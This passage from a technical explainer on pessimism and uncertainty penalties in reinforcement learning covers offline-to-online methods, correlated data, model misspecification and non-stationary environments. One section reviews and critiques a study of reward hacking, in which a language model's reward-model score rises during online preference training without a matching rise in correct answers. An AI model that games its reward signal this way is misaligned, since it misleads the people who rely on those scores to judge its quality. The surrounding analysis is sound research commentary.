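With a table of values instead of a network, and half the squared error as the prediction error, the simplified loss has an exact solution. The agent values each action at its observed average minus

α × (the action's share of the random actions / its share of the data − 1).

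Suppose one action makes up 90% of the data and another makes up 10%, and the random actions are split evenly between them. With α = 0.1, the rare action loses 0.40 and the common one gains 0.04. If the log contains 100 observations, ten are of the rare action, and its Hoeffding penalty is 0.39, close to the 0.40 it loses. With a million observations, the Hoeffding penalty falls to 0.004, but the rare action still loses 0.40.

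The loss therefore has the same defect as the CROP method, and the designer has to lower α as the dataset grows.

### Tuning the penalty on held-out experience

Instead of fixing λ in advance, an agent can adjust it according to the critics' errors. Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan (2024), in *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic*, begin with a simple identity:

true value − pessimistic estimate = (true value − mean estimate) + λ × spread.

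If the true value is 10 and the spread is 1, a penalty with λ = 1 corrects a mean estimate of 11 to 10, but it lowers a mean estimate of 9 to 8, doubling the error. Pessimism improves accuracy only when the critics overestimate, and the spread alone isn't enough to tell whether they do.

Penalties also add up over a plan, as they do for the Bayesian agent. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 in every state leaves the mean estimate 9.9 below the true value. The critics can reach the true value only if λ times their spread falls to zero. Nauman and colleagues found that the spread never reached zero on standard robot-control benchmarks, so they argue that λ itself must fall.

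This differs from reducing pessimism without new evidence. Disagreement that would remain even with unlimited data isn't epistemic uncertainty, and a fixed λ would penalize it permanently.

Their method, Validation Pessimism Learning, puts a small random share of new transitions into a separate buffer that the actor and critics never train on. At each update, the agent draws a batch from this buffer and applies

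λ ← λ − step size × gradient of (value − reward − γ × pessimistic value of next state)².

For example, suppose the critic values an action at 10, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the next state has a mean value of 10.5 and a spread of 1. With λ = 1, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 9.55, which is below the critic's estimate of 10. The gradient is 0.81, so a step size of 0.1 lowers λ to about 0.92. If this were the only transition, λ would settle at 0.5, where the target equals 10. When the target is above the estimate, the rule raises λ.

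In the version accepted for the IJCAI 2025 conference, Nauman and colleagues tested the rule on 20 simulated movement and manipulation tasks, with ten runs of each. The rule gave a lower value error than rival ways of adjusting λ, and the agent learned faster, especially on manipulation tasks. Holding back transitions hurt performance at first, but this effect faded as training went on.

The rule measures whether the critics' estimates are consistent with one another, not how accurate they are. If every value is too high by 10 and the discount factor is 0.99, the two sides of the comparison differ by only 0.1. The held-out transitions also come from the same trajectories as the training data, so they are not a fully independent check.

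Other methods reduce pessimism on a schedule. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, shift the actions used in training towards those with a high lower bound, and shrink the largest allowed shift to zero as training proceeds. They reason that the policy needs less pessimism as it improves with training. More training can reduce errors in fitting the data, but the dataset is fixed, so the agent has no more evidence about a rare action at the last step than at the first.

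### A level for each state

A single λ also does not account for the possibility that a dataset covers some states well and others poorly. Upadhyay's UNIQ sets the degree of caution separately for each state. It builds on implicit Q-learning, which learns only from logged actions and values each state at an expectile of those actions' values. A parameter, τ, sets the expectile, which is the average at τ = 0.5 and approaches the value of the best logged action as τ approaches 1. For example, if a state has two equally common logged actions worth 0 and 1, the state's value is τ.

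UNIQ chooses τ as follows:

1. On held-out transitions, it computes the gap |reward + γ × value of next state − value of state|. Let q be a high percentile of these gaps, such as the 90th.
2. It divides the ensemble's spread in each state by q to get a scaled uncertainty, u(s).
3. It sets τ(s) = τ_min + (τ_max − τ_min) × S(−b(u(s) − 1)), where S is a smooth step from 0 to 1 and b controls its steepness.

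With τ between 0.5 and 0.9 and b = 5, τ is 0.89 for a state with u = 0.2, 0.70 for u = 1, and 0.50 for u = 2. UNIQ also subtracts κ times the spread from the next state's value when it trains the critic.

The first step uses conformal prediction, a method that sets a threshold from held-out errors without assuming they follow a particular distribution. It guarantees that a new transition's gap is below q about 90% of the time, provided the transition comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

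Upadhyay tested UNIQ on nine datasets of simulated robot movement from D4RL, a standard benchmark where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. UNIQ averaged 85.2 over three runs, compared with 81.6 for implicit Q-learning and 92.9 for EDAC, which uses a large ensemble and an estimated ten times as much memory. UNIQ beat implicit Q-learning by 0.1 to 1.5 points on the three HalfCheetah datasets and by 1.2 to 8.1 points on the other six.

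Calibration didn't remove the need to tune κ. In a smaller test with κ = 1, UNIQ scored 77.4 on one dataset and 13.7 on another, so it uses different values of κ for different tasks. Removing the division by q lowered the score on the second dataset from 59.3 to 16.1. The 59.3 comes from one of three runs that average 101.6 in the main results. The other two would have had to average 123, well above every score in the comparison, so the runs were probably scored differently in the two tests. This makes the size of UNIQ's advantage uncertain.

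The conformal guarantee holds only on average, over transitions like those in the log. If 5% of the log comes from one narrow bridge and the new policy crosses it constantly, the gap can exceed q on every crossing without violating a 90% guarantee. Upadhyay acknowledges that q is only a global scale factor, with no guarantee for individual states, and that coverage holds only at the time of calibration. The value networks keep changing afterwards, and q took about 300,000 training steps to stabilize. Random rewards also widen the gaps, so in a noisier environment q is larger and the same disagreement leads to less caution.

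### When the agent starts to act

An agent trained offline often performs worse when it begins to learn online. One cause is that conservative training has set its value estimates too low. Suppose a familiar action is worth 10, but the penalty has pushed its estimate down to 4. The agent tries another action and finds it is worth 6. The new action looks better, so the agent abandons the familiar one until it has corrected the low estimate.

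Cal-QL, which Nakamoto and colleagues published in 2023, addresses this by limiting how far conservative Q-learning can push values down. The extra loss stops lowering an action's estimated value once the estimate falls to the value of a reference policy, usually the logging policy. If that policy is worth 8 in the example, the familiar action's estimate stays near 8 or above, so the agent doesn't switch to a newly discovered action worth 6.

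Another cause is the sudden change in data when the agent starts training on its own experience. The critics can lose what they learned from the log before they have enough new data to replace it. Zhou and colleagues' WSRL (2025) therefore begins with a warm-up, in which the pretrained policy collects data for a while without changing. The agent then trains on this data and new experience, and no longer needs the old dataset.

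Too much caution can also stop useful exploration. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) studies safety critics, which predict how much harm an action will cause. Conservative versions raise the predicted harm for almost every action, so the agent can't distinguish dangerous actions from merely unfamiliar ones. If the agent also gives safety a high weight, nearly every action looks unsafe and learning stalls.

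Their remedy applies more pressure where the critic is uncertain. It computes

u = gᵀ (Σ ggᵀ + δI)⁻¹ g,

where g lists how strongly the prediction depends on each of the network's weights, and δ is a small constant. This has the same form as the penalty for linear features, with g in place of the features and no square root. The method weights the conservative loss by ln(1 + u) and doubles the weight if the predicted cost is above average.

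Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer safety violations, with similar or higher rewards. But the sum covers only one batch of data, so it measures how unusual an example is within that batch, and u does not necessarily fall as the agent gains experience.

### Old tasks and new ones

The experiment that motivated *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* suggested that the best amount of pessimism can also depend on whether the task has changed. The paper tests this further with an optimistic and a pessimistic policy from each of four datasets. The optimistic policy has a high predicted return, while the pessimistic one keeps to states and actions where the learned model is confident. Both then learn online for 100,000 steps, either on the original task or on a new one with stronger gravity, more friction, added noise and altered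 rewards.

| Offline dataset | Old task, optimistic | Old task, pessimistic | New task, optimistic | New task, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 48.4 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 12.8 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | 56.2 | 85.9 | 54.5 | 53.0 |
| Hopper, random | 45.7 | 100.6 | 74.2 | 31.6 |
| Hopper, replay | 78.6 | 102.2 | 86.5 | 37.7 |
| Average | 57.2 | 86.2 | 68.2 | 33.8 |

The pessimistic policy did better on every old task and the optimistic one did better on every new task, although one of these differences is very small. More offline data would not show which task comes next, so dataset size can't determine how cautious the policy should be.

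HiP3, the paper's method for choosing policies online, first narrows the pool to the five policies that do best in a short trial. At each step, only the chosen policy learns. Unlike the budget algorithm for bandits, HiP3 doesn't protect a safe benchmark while it explores.

Across 12 datasets, HiP3 averaged 88.6 on the old tasks and 77.3 on the new ones, while Cal-QL averaged 65.7 and 44.3. MBPO, which had no offline training and learned online for the same 100,000 steps, beat Cal-QL with averages of 71.9 and 59.4. On six harder variants of the new tasks, HiP3 averaged 66.1 and WSRL averaged 52.9.

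HiP3 gets extra interaction with the target task from its initial trial, which runs each policy in the pool for up to 500 steps. With 100 policies, this can add 50,000 steps that the fine-tuning budget doesn't include. When HiP3 ranked the policies from offline data instead, its average on four new tasks fell only from 82.1 to 78.4, so the trial explains little of its lead.

HiP3's performance also dropped early, and on the old tasks the drop was more than twice as large as Cal-QL's. In 24 runs, HiP3 took a median of 12,000 steps to return to its starting performance, and the slowest run took 38,000. The paper suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback during this period.

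### Conservative preference training and reward hacking

Developers of language models face a related choice. In direct preference optimization, a model learns from pairs of answers ranked by people or other models. A setting called β controls how closely the model stays to a reference model, and a higher, more conservative β keeps it closer. Developers may then train the model further online, using scores from a learned reward model. The risk is reward hacking, in which the score rises without a matching improvement in the quality it is supposed to measure.

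Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that conservative training made a model more prone to this. They trained Qwen3-14B on general preference data at three values of β, then trained each version online on school maths questions. Three small reward models scored the answers, and the true measure was the share of correct answers.

They divided the reward-model score and the accuracy each by its starting size, then subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward-model ratio. They defined damage as the total of this gap over the periods of the run when it was positive.

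| β | Damage | Disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high β narrows the range of answers the model gives. The reward models disagree more about these answers, and online training exploits their errors. They think the underlying problem is that the two stages measure quality differently, so staying close to the reference under one measure doesn't protect against flaws in the other. As future work, they suggest lowering β when the reward models disagree more, which reverses the usual rule of being more cautious when uncertainty is higher.

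The evidence for this mechanism is weak. The entropy of the models' output, a measure of its variety, was almost the same at all three settings (0.81 to 0.82). The paper's main text states that entropy should fall as β rises, but the proof in its appendix leads to the opposite result. Answers from the high-β model were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data, although disagreement among the reward models about those answers was greater.

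The three damage totals also may not be comparable. The gap was negative for most of each run, and in the low-β run it reached about −3 million. This would happen if the first test batch had no correct answers, because the calculation would then divide by almost zero, and any later correct answer would produce a huge negative gap, which the damage total ignores.

The online stage also differed between the models, because a higher β pulled a model more strongly back toward its starting point. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of conservative offline training from that of the online setting. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between repeated runs, and three results would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. Its recommended limit of β = 1.08 comes from a curve with three free parameters fitted to three points. The study gives a reason to test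 whether offline conservatism carries over to online training, but it doesn't establish that more conservatism generally leads to more hacking.

### Planning without a penalty

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, first released in December 2025, makes a stronger case against penalties, arguing for the Bayes-adaptive approach with no uncertainty penalty when the agent can keep learning after deployment.

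Its bandit example has one arm that gives a reward of 1 half the time and a second arm that never appears in the data. A sufficiently pessimistic agent plays the first arm for all 100 rounds. The Bayesian agent tries the second arm and keeps whichever does better. If it spends ten rounds on the test and then chooses correctly, its expected total reward is 3 lower than the pessimistic agent's when the second arm gives a reward of 1 20% of the time, and 30 higher when it does so 80% of the time.

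In larger problems, removing the penalty brings back the overestimation that the penalty was there to control. The paper's method, NEUBAY, controls it by planning much further ahead. The agent imagines H steps in a learned model, adds up the discounted rewards, and uses the critic only for what comes after:

target = H imagined rewards + γ^H × critic's value at the end.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the critic's value has 95% of its full weight after 5 steps, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500. A longer imagined trajectory therefore reduces the effect of the critic's overestimates, but lets more errors from the learned model accumulate. NEUBAY uses an ensemble of 100 models, draws one for each imagined trajectory, and stops the trajectory when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. Many trajectories run for hundreds of steps.

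| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL movement | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL movement | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robotic hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Ant mazes | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

(In the last two rows, the rival is the best of those that also learn a model of the environment.)

NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies and on 5 of 7 with medium-quality data and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with medium-quality data and narrow coverage. This fits the earlier results on coverage, since an agent with a poor log has more to gain from considering actions the log doesn't contain.

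Adding a penalty to NEUBAY helped on some datasets and hurt on others, and no single setting suited them all. On the D4RL movement tasks, the average was 80.1 without a penalty, 80.4 with a mild one and 57.4 with the strongest. One Hopper dataset improved from 54.2 to 105.8 with a suitable penalty. On the four ant mazes where NEUBAY scored above zero, even the mildest penalty cut its average from 43.2 to 5.0. The researchers also tuned two other settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which is common in this field but impossible for a truly offline agent.

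NEUBAY is still somewhat cautious, since it does not plan through regions where its models disagree too much. But a stricter cut-off, which stopped trajectories at the 90th percentile of disagreement, lowered its average score on the D4RL movement tasks to 22.5, because shorter plans relied more on the critic's inflated values. The paper recommends the method where the agent can adapt after deployment, and suggests restoring the penalty in safety-critical settings, where the agent may be unable to safely run the experiments that the Bayesian approach relies on.

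## When the count grows faster than knowledge

The Hoeffding penalty is valid if the n observations are independent and come from the situation in which the agent will act. When either condition fails, n overstates what the agent knows. If the observations are correlated, the penalty should still fall as 1/√n but be larger at every n. If the model is wrong or the environment changes, the penalty should stop falling at some level above zero, and sometimes it should rise again.

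### Correlated observations

A robot that reads a sensor a hundred times a second collects many readings that are almost copies of each other. Suppose each observation has a correlation of ρ with the one before it, ρ² with the one before that, and so on. The variance of the average is then larger than for independent observations by a factor of about

1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ).

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the data at hand. Here it is about

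n(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

*Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data* (Zięba, 2010) reviews this formula and similar ones, which researchers in meteorology and elsewhere have worked out independently since at least 1935.

Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Hoeffding's Lemma for General Markov Chains and Its Applications to Statistical Learning*, put the same factor into Hoeffding's inequality. For rewards between 0 and 1, their result gives the penalty

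√( (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) × ln(1/δ) / 2n ),

where λ measures how slowly the influence of earlier observations fades. No smaller factor works in general. Their example is a sequence that repeats its last value with probability λ and otherwise draws a new one. In that sequence λ equals ρ, and the variance of a long average is larger by exactly this factor.

The table applies the penalty to the earlier worked example, where a safe action pays 0.50 and a new one averages 0.60.

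| Correlation ρ | Observations worth one independent one | Trials before the agent accepts the new action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 450 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 2,850 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 29,800 |

An agent that ignores a correlation of 0.9 accepts the new action at n = 150, when it has the equivalent of about eight independent observations. If the action's true average reward is 0.50 and its rewards are 0 or 1, its observed average at that point will be 0.60 or more about 28% of the time, compared with 0.7% if all 150 observations were independent.

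More data usually help in the end, but sampling the same period more often helps only up to a limit. One of Zięba's examples is a signal recorded for 286 seconds, whose correlations fade with a time constant of 239 milliseconds. A hundred evenly spaced readings are as informative as a hundred independent ones, but six hundred are only as informative as about 460, and ten thousand as 598. Taking more readings can't raise that number, so the 5% penalty can't safely fall below 0.05. A designer who makes a robot record ten times as many steps per second may likewise multiply n by ten but add almost no information.

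The penalty also depends on where the data start. If a state can be up to 20 times as likely at the start as in the long run, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(20/δ) in Fan and colleagues' result. At δ = 0.05, this makes the penalty about 40% larger.

An agent can estimate the correction by cutting its data into long blocks and averaging each one. If the variance of the block averages is 19 times what it would be for independent data, the agent should divide n by 19. Each block must be longer than the period over which results are correlated, so an agent can't use a log from a single winter to estimate how much results vary between seasons. If each episode starts afresh and the policy stays fixed, the agent can count episodes instead of steps, which is simpler and more cautious.

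### SHAPO's constant perturbation

*SHAPO* deals with an unknown effective sample size by not using one. It modifies algorithms that train a policy network on tasks where unsafe behaviour has a cost. At each update, the agent

1. finds the small change in the network's weights that would raise its estimated return fastest;
2. moves the opposite way, to a worse policy at a distance δ from the current one, measured by relative entropy;
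3. finds the best direction of improvement from that worse policy;
4. applies this improvement to the original policy.

The link with pessimism comes from treating the network's weights as uncertain, with a bell-shaped distribution that narrows as 1/√n. The worse policy in step 2 is then the most likely one whose return is at the α-quantile, provided that

δ = z_α² / (2n).

The main effect is on rare actions. In a simplified case with δ = 0.005, an unsafe action three standard deviations from the policy's usual one has about 30% more influence on the update than normal, while an equally rare good action has about 24% less. With δ = 0.0001, the value that most often gave the best results in the experiments, both changes are about 4%.

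For the level of pessimism to stay fixed, δ should fall as 1/n. The paper's preferred method instead keeps δ constant, so the level of pessimism it implies becomes stricter as n grows.

| Independent samples n | Level implied by δ = 0.0001 | δ implied by a 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33% | 0.00135 |
| 13,500 | 5% | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 260,000 | 0.0000135 |
| 10,000,000 | about 10⁻⁴³⁶ | 0.000000135 |

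Runs in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, last 10 million steps. A δ of 0.0001 therefore matches a 5% level at the end of a run only if about 740 steps carry as much information as one independent sample. In the simple model above, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.997 between successive steps. If every step were independent, the agent would be guarding against a case too improbable to matter in practice.

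The researchers give two reasons for keeping δ constant. First, the effective sample size is hard to measure in these tasks, and the number of steps may grow much faster, so a δ based on the step count could fall almost to zero while the agent still had a lot to learn. This is a good reason to distrust the step count. Second, they argue that weak pessimism early in training leaves room to explore, while stronger pessimism later protects against remaining errors. This doesn't follow from the quantile argument, which calls for the largest adjustment when data are scarcest.

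Another justification for a constant δ is that SHAPO works with on-policy algorithms, which estimate each update from experience with the current policy. If each batch is the same size, the relevant n may hardly grow during training, in which case a constant δ amounts to a roughly constant level.

The experiments compared SHAPO with several existing methods over five runs each, in two Safety Gym tasks and two simulated walking tasks. SHAPO consistently improved safety, reward or both. A separate comparison of schedules used the total number of steps as n and fixed either the level or δ. Both versions beat a baseline that adjusts the weight on safety costs during training. On one navigation task, levels of 1% and 40% both did well, even though δ is about 84 times larger at 1% than at 40%.

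This comparison can't show which schedule is right. δ falls below 0.00001, the smallest constant value in the researchers' main search, after about 270,000 steps at a 1% level and about 3,200 at a 40% level. So the adjustment was tiny for at least 97% of a 10-million-step run, and the researchers found that a very small constant δ gives about the same results as the baseline. Pessimism may matter mostly at the start, or some of the gain may have come from a separate change SHAPO makes to how the critic is trained. The researchers measured costs and rewards but didn't check whether returns fell below the supposed 5% quantile 5% of the time. Testing the rate itself would require an independent estimate of n and schedules that spread the same total adjustment differently over training.

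### Certainty about a false answer

After the correction for correlation, the penalty can still shrink to zero. If the agent's model is wrong, this can be a mistake even with unlimited independent data.

*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that when the true model may lie outside the prior, the posterior concentrates, under certain conditions, on the available models closest to the truth in relative entropy. The agent can therefore become certain of the closest model it can represent, even if that model is bad for the decision at hand.

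*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) gives an example with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. An agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one loses 1, and staying out pays 0. The agent considers only two possible chances of heads, 90% and 40%, and at first gives them equal weight.

The 40% model is closer to the truth. After 20 tosses with 12 heads, the odds in its favour are about 100 to 1, and after 100 tosses with the same share of heads, they are about ten billion to 1. The agent therefore bets on tails, expecting to gain 0.20 per toss, but loses that amount on average.

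A low quantile only delays this. An agent that acts on the 5% quantile doesn't bet for about 13 tosses, until the 90% model has less than 5% of the posterior, and then bets on tails permanently. With a one-in-a-million quantile, it starts betting after about 60 tosses. The penalty vanishes because the agent has ruled out the only other model it can represent.

The posterior doesn't always settle on the closest model, either. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted curves to simulated data. About half the points had a random input between −1 and 1 and an output that was just noise around zero. The rest had an input and output of exactly zero. The best curve is the flat line at zero, which was among the agent's models and had substantial prior weight. But every model wrongly assumed the same amount of noise at every point.

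As the data grew, the posterior moved to more and more complicated curves and predicted poorly. The exact points cause the trouble, even though they look helpful. A mixture of complicated curves can agree at zero and disagree elsewhere, which imitates the uneven noise that no single model allows. In a related test with one large model, the posterior eventually found the flat line, but needed far more data than a correct model would.

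Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior. In one of their examples η was about 0.4, which makes each observation count as 0.4 of an observation. If a count-based penalty used the same discount, it would be about 58% larger. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η by how well the posterior predicts each new observation from the earlier ones. SafeBayes did much better than ordinary Bayesian updating when the noise model was wrong and hardly worse when the noise model was right. They say it remains to be seen how often such failures occur with real data.

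This discount can stop the posterior from moving to a worse model, but it can't add a model the agent lacks. With η = 0.4, Lanzani's agent would still start betting on tails, after about 32 tosses instead of 13.

### A floor under the penalty

Suppose a wrong model or a badly calibrated sensor makes an action's average too high by up to b. The penalty has to cover this bias as well as chance:

penalty = b + √(ln 20 / 2n).

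As n grows, the second term goes to zero but the first stays at b, so the penalty never falls below b. The two terms are equal at n = ln 20 / (2b²), and beyond that point more data can at most halve the penalty.

| Largest bias b | n at which the floor takes over | Penalty at n = 100,000 | Trials before accepting 0.60 over 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0.004 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 15,000 | 0.014 | 185 |
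| 0.02 | 3,700 | 0.024 | 230 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 0.054 | 600 |
| 0.10 | 150 | 0.104 | never |

Using only the larger term as the penalty isn't enough. If the average is too high by b, then at large n it exceeds the true value by b plus a small chance error. A penalty of b would therefore leave the low end above the true value about half the time.

Like other penalties, the floor adds up over a plan. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bias of 0.01 per step becomes a bias of 1 in the total.

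Like the fixed part of a robust agent's radius, b has to come from outside the data, for example from trials on the real system. If m such trials show no discrepancy, the bias could still be as large as about √(ln 20 / 2m), or 0.05 for m = 600. The floor can therefore fall as the number of real trials grows.

Bayesian intervals don't add this floor on their own. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (2012) shows that the posterior of a wrong model can still approach a bell curve, even though its intervals need not contain the target value at their stated rate. The shape of the posterior may therefore give the agent no sign of the problem.

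### Caution that follows the model's fit

Sometimes the agent can see that its model fits badly, even if it has no better one. Lanzani proposes a rule that makes caution depend on the fit. After t observations, the agent computes

λ_t = (log-likelihood of the best unrestricted model − log-likelihood of its own best model) / (c × t),

where c is a constant. For a coin, the best unrestricted model uses the observed frequency of heads. A higher λ makes the agent plan for outcomes further from its own model's predictions.

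If one of the agent's models is true, the difference in the numerator stays small, so λ falls to zero as the data grow. If none is true, the numerator grows in proportion to t and λ settles at a positive level, which is about 0.081/c in the coin example. With c = 0.1, the agent eventually values the bet on tails at −0.19 and declines it. With c = 0.4, it values the bet at +0.10 and keeps betting and losing. The agent's decision changes at c = 0.2.

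Lanzani also shows why the agent divides by t. If the divisor grows faster than t, the agent's caution disappears even when its models are wrong, and it ends up acting like an ordinary Bayesian. If the divisor grows more slowly, such as √t, even a slight misfit eventually makes the agent plan for the worst case its models allow. Dividing by t lets the agent do almost as well as a safe guarantee when its models are wrong, and almost as well as possible when one is right or nearly right.

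The result holds only if the same model fits best whichever action the agent takes and c suits the decision. Lanzani's agent is neutral about which of its own models is true, so a pessimistic agent would have to add this caution to its usual penalty for limited data.

Caution of this kind can rise and fall repeatedly. Lanzani describes a central bank whose models fit the results of a conservative monetary policy well. As its caution fades, the bank tries a more aggressive policy. The models fit those results badly, so the bank becomes cautious again and returns to the conservative policy. The cycle can continue indefinitely, because a good fit under one policy is no evidence of a good fit under the other.

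### Discounting old data in a changing environment

An environment that changes makes old observations misleading. A common remedy is to give them less weight. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analyse a discounted count, in which an observation from k rounds ago counts as γᵏ. If the agent plays the same arm in every round, the count approaches

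1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1 / (1 − γ).

The agent's count never passes this limit, however long it acts. If the agent uses the discounted count in the standard penalty, the penalty never falls below √((1 − γ) ln 20 / 2).

| γ | Limit of the count | Lasting penalty | Low end for an average of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
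| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.56 |

With γ = 0.99, the agent never accepts the new action over a safe one worth 0.50. Using the discounted count makes the agent somewhat more cautious than the variance requires, because a discounted average has the same variance as a plain average of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) independent observations, almost twice the discounted count. The extra margin covers some of the error that arises because the average lags behind changes.

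A sliding window does much the same by counting only the last τ rounds, and so does the cap that Suilen and colleagues put on the weight of old data.

How long an agent should remember depends on how often its environment changes. For rewards between 0 and 1, Garivier and Moulines suggest γ = 1 − √r/4, where r is the average number of changes per round. One change every 1,000 rounds limits the count to about 126 observations and leaves a lasting penalty of 0.11. One change every 100,000 rounds limits it to about 1,265 observations and leaves a penalty of 0.03, so making changes a hundred times rarer only cuts the penalty to about a third. Garivier and Moulines chose this setting to limit an optimistic agent's regret, and a different setting might suit a pessimistic agent better.

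In one simulation, three arms start with success rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The third arm's rate rises to 0.9 at round 3,000 and returns to 0.4 at round 5,000. Ordinary UCB responded quickly to the rise, because it had tried that arm so rarely that its range was still wide, but it responded very slowly to the fall. After 2,000 rounds at 0.9, the arm's average would need another 8,000 rounds at 0.4 to drop to 0.5, ignoring the bonuses. With the simulation's window of about 1,200 rounds, the same drop takes fewer than 1,000 rounds. Both the discounted and the windowed agents returned to the best arm much sooner than ordinary UCB.

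Discounting also raises the penalty on a neglected action. With γ = 0.99, a count of 100 falls to 50 after 69 rounds without the action and to 10 after 229, so the penalty rises from 0.12 to 0.39. This rise is justified in a changing environment, though not in a fixed one, because the old evidence has become less reliable. But it also gives a pessimist another reason to avoid the action. Garivier and Moulines prove that a policy that rarely tries an action can take a long time to detect that it has become the best. A pessimist in a changing environment therefore needs to try some actions that it would not choose under its own rule.

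If the change is gradual, the agent can add a separate allowance for it. Suppose an action's mean can drift by at most v per round and the agent plays it in every round. The average of the last W rounds can then lag behind the current mean by about vW/2, and the penalty becomes

√(ln 20 / 2W) + vW/2.

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. For v = 0.0001, the best window is about 530 rounds, with a penalty of 0.08. For v = 0.001, it is about 114 rounds, with a penalty of 0.17, so the new action, which averages 0.60, would never pass.

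*Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) shows that a window causes a further problem in an MDP. If the agent observed one action early in the window and another late in it, the combined observations can describe an environment that never existed. A journey between two states that really takes a few steps can then appear to take about as many steps as the window is long, which can ruin the agent's plans.

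Cheung and colleagues solve this by making the uncertainty set wider than the number of observations in the window would require. Their agent is optimistic, so the extra width lets it consider models in which every state is easy to reach. For a pessimist, the same widening would lower the estimated values. Their second algorithm has a guarantee of the same order. It adjusts the settings as it learns, so the agent doesn't need to know in advance how much the environment will change.

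### When the agent changes its own data

Even in a fixed environment, learning changes which states the agent visits. Suppose a state makes up 1% of a million observations, and a new policy spends half its time there. A penalty based on the 10,000 observations of that state would be 0.012, but a single global count of all million would reduce it to 0.0012, which is too small. Keeping separate counts for each state and action, as pessimistic value iteration does, avoids this mistake.

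SHAPO relies on a theorem by Schulman and colleagues that limits how far an estimate based on the old policy's states can be wrong about a new policy. The limit is

(distance between the policies) × 4γ/(1 − γ)² × (largest advantage),

where the distance is the largest relative entropy in any state, and the advantage is how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average. The number of observations doesn't appear. With γ = 0.9 and a largest advantage of 1, a distance of 0.0001 allows an error of 0.036, and a distance of 0.01 allows an error of 3.6. More data from the old policy would leave both figures unchanged. The researchers use this to explain why SHAPO becomes unstable when δ is too large.

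After a policy update, the agent should recalculate its penalties for the states the new policy visits. If many of those states have low counts, it should make a smaller update or collect new data before changing the policy again.

### Comparing predicted and realised errors

An agent can check its schedule by predicting an action's average reward and comparing the prediction with a large new batch of results. The typical gap at different values of n helps identify the fault. The table gives this gap for rewards with a standard deviation of 0.5, assuming the new batch is large enough to have almost no chance error.

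| Situation | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | What the schedule should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent data, correct model | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.005 | keep the standard penalty |
| Correlation of 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.069 | 0.022 | divide n by 19 |
| Bias of 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.052 | 0.050 | add a floor of 0.05 |
| Drift of 0.00005 per round, no discounting | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.25 | discount old data |

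Correlation makes the gap larger by a constant factor, and bias makes it level off. With drift, the gap first shrinks and then grows as old data accumulate. When an update changes the policy, the gap suddenly increases, mainly in states that the old policy rarely visited.

The agent can also count how often results fall below its predicted low end. If the penalty is set so that 5% of results should fall below it, 11 or more in 100 independent checks would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. After that many, the agent should raise its penalty until the rate returns to about 5%, and lower it only as new evidence arrives. If it checks continuously, it needs a test that remains valid under repeated checking, or false alarms will keep it permanently cautious.

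With the standard penalty, an agent needs about 150 new observations to confirm that an action's value has dropped by 0.10, the same number it needs to accept a new action that is better by 0.10. Until then, it overvalues the action. A designer who expects sudden changes should therefore keep some penalty even while every check is passing.

The new batch must also come from a source that can expose the agent's errors. Held-out data from the same log can reveal correlation, but share any bias in the simulator or sensor that produced the log. An agent's own experience covers only the actions it takes, so it can't show a pessimistic agent that it has become too cautious about the others. A check on average errors can also miss a failure too rare to appear in the batch.

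## Rare and irreversible harm

A failure that happens once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 trials. If that happens, an agent that sets its penalty from those trials has no evidence of the failure. If the harm is irreversible, the agent can't wait to see it and adjust afterwards.

### What a clean record proves

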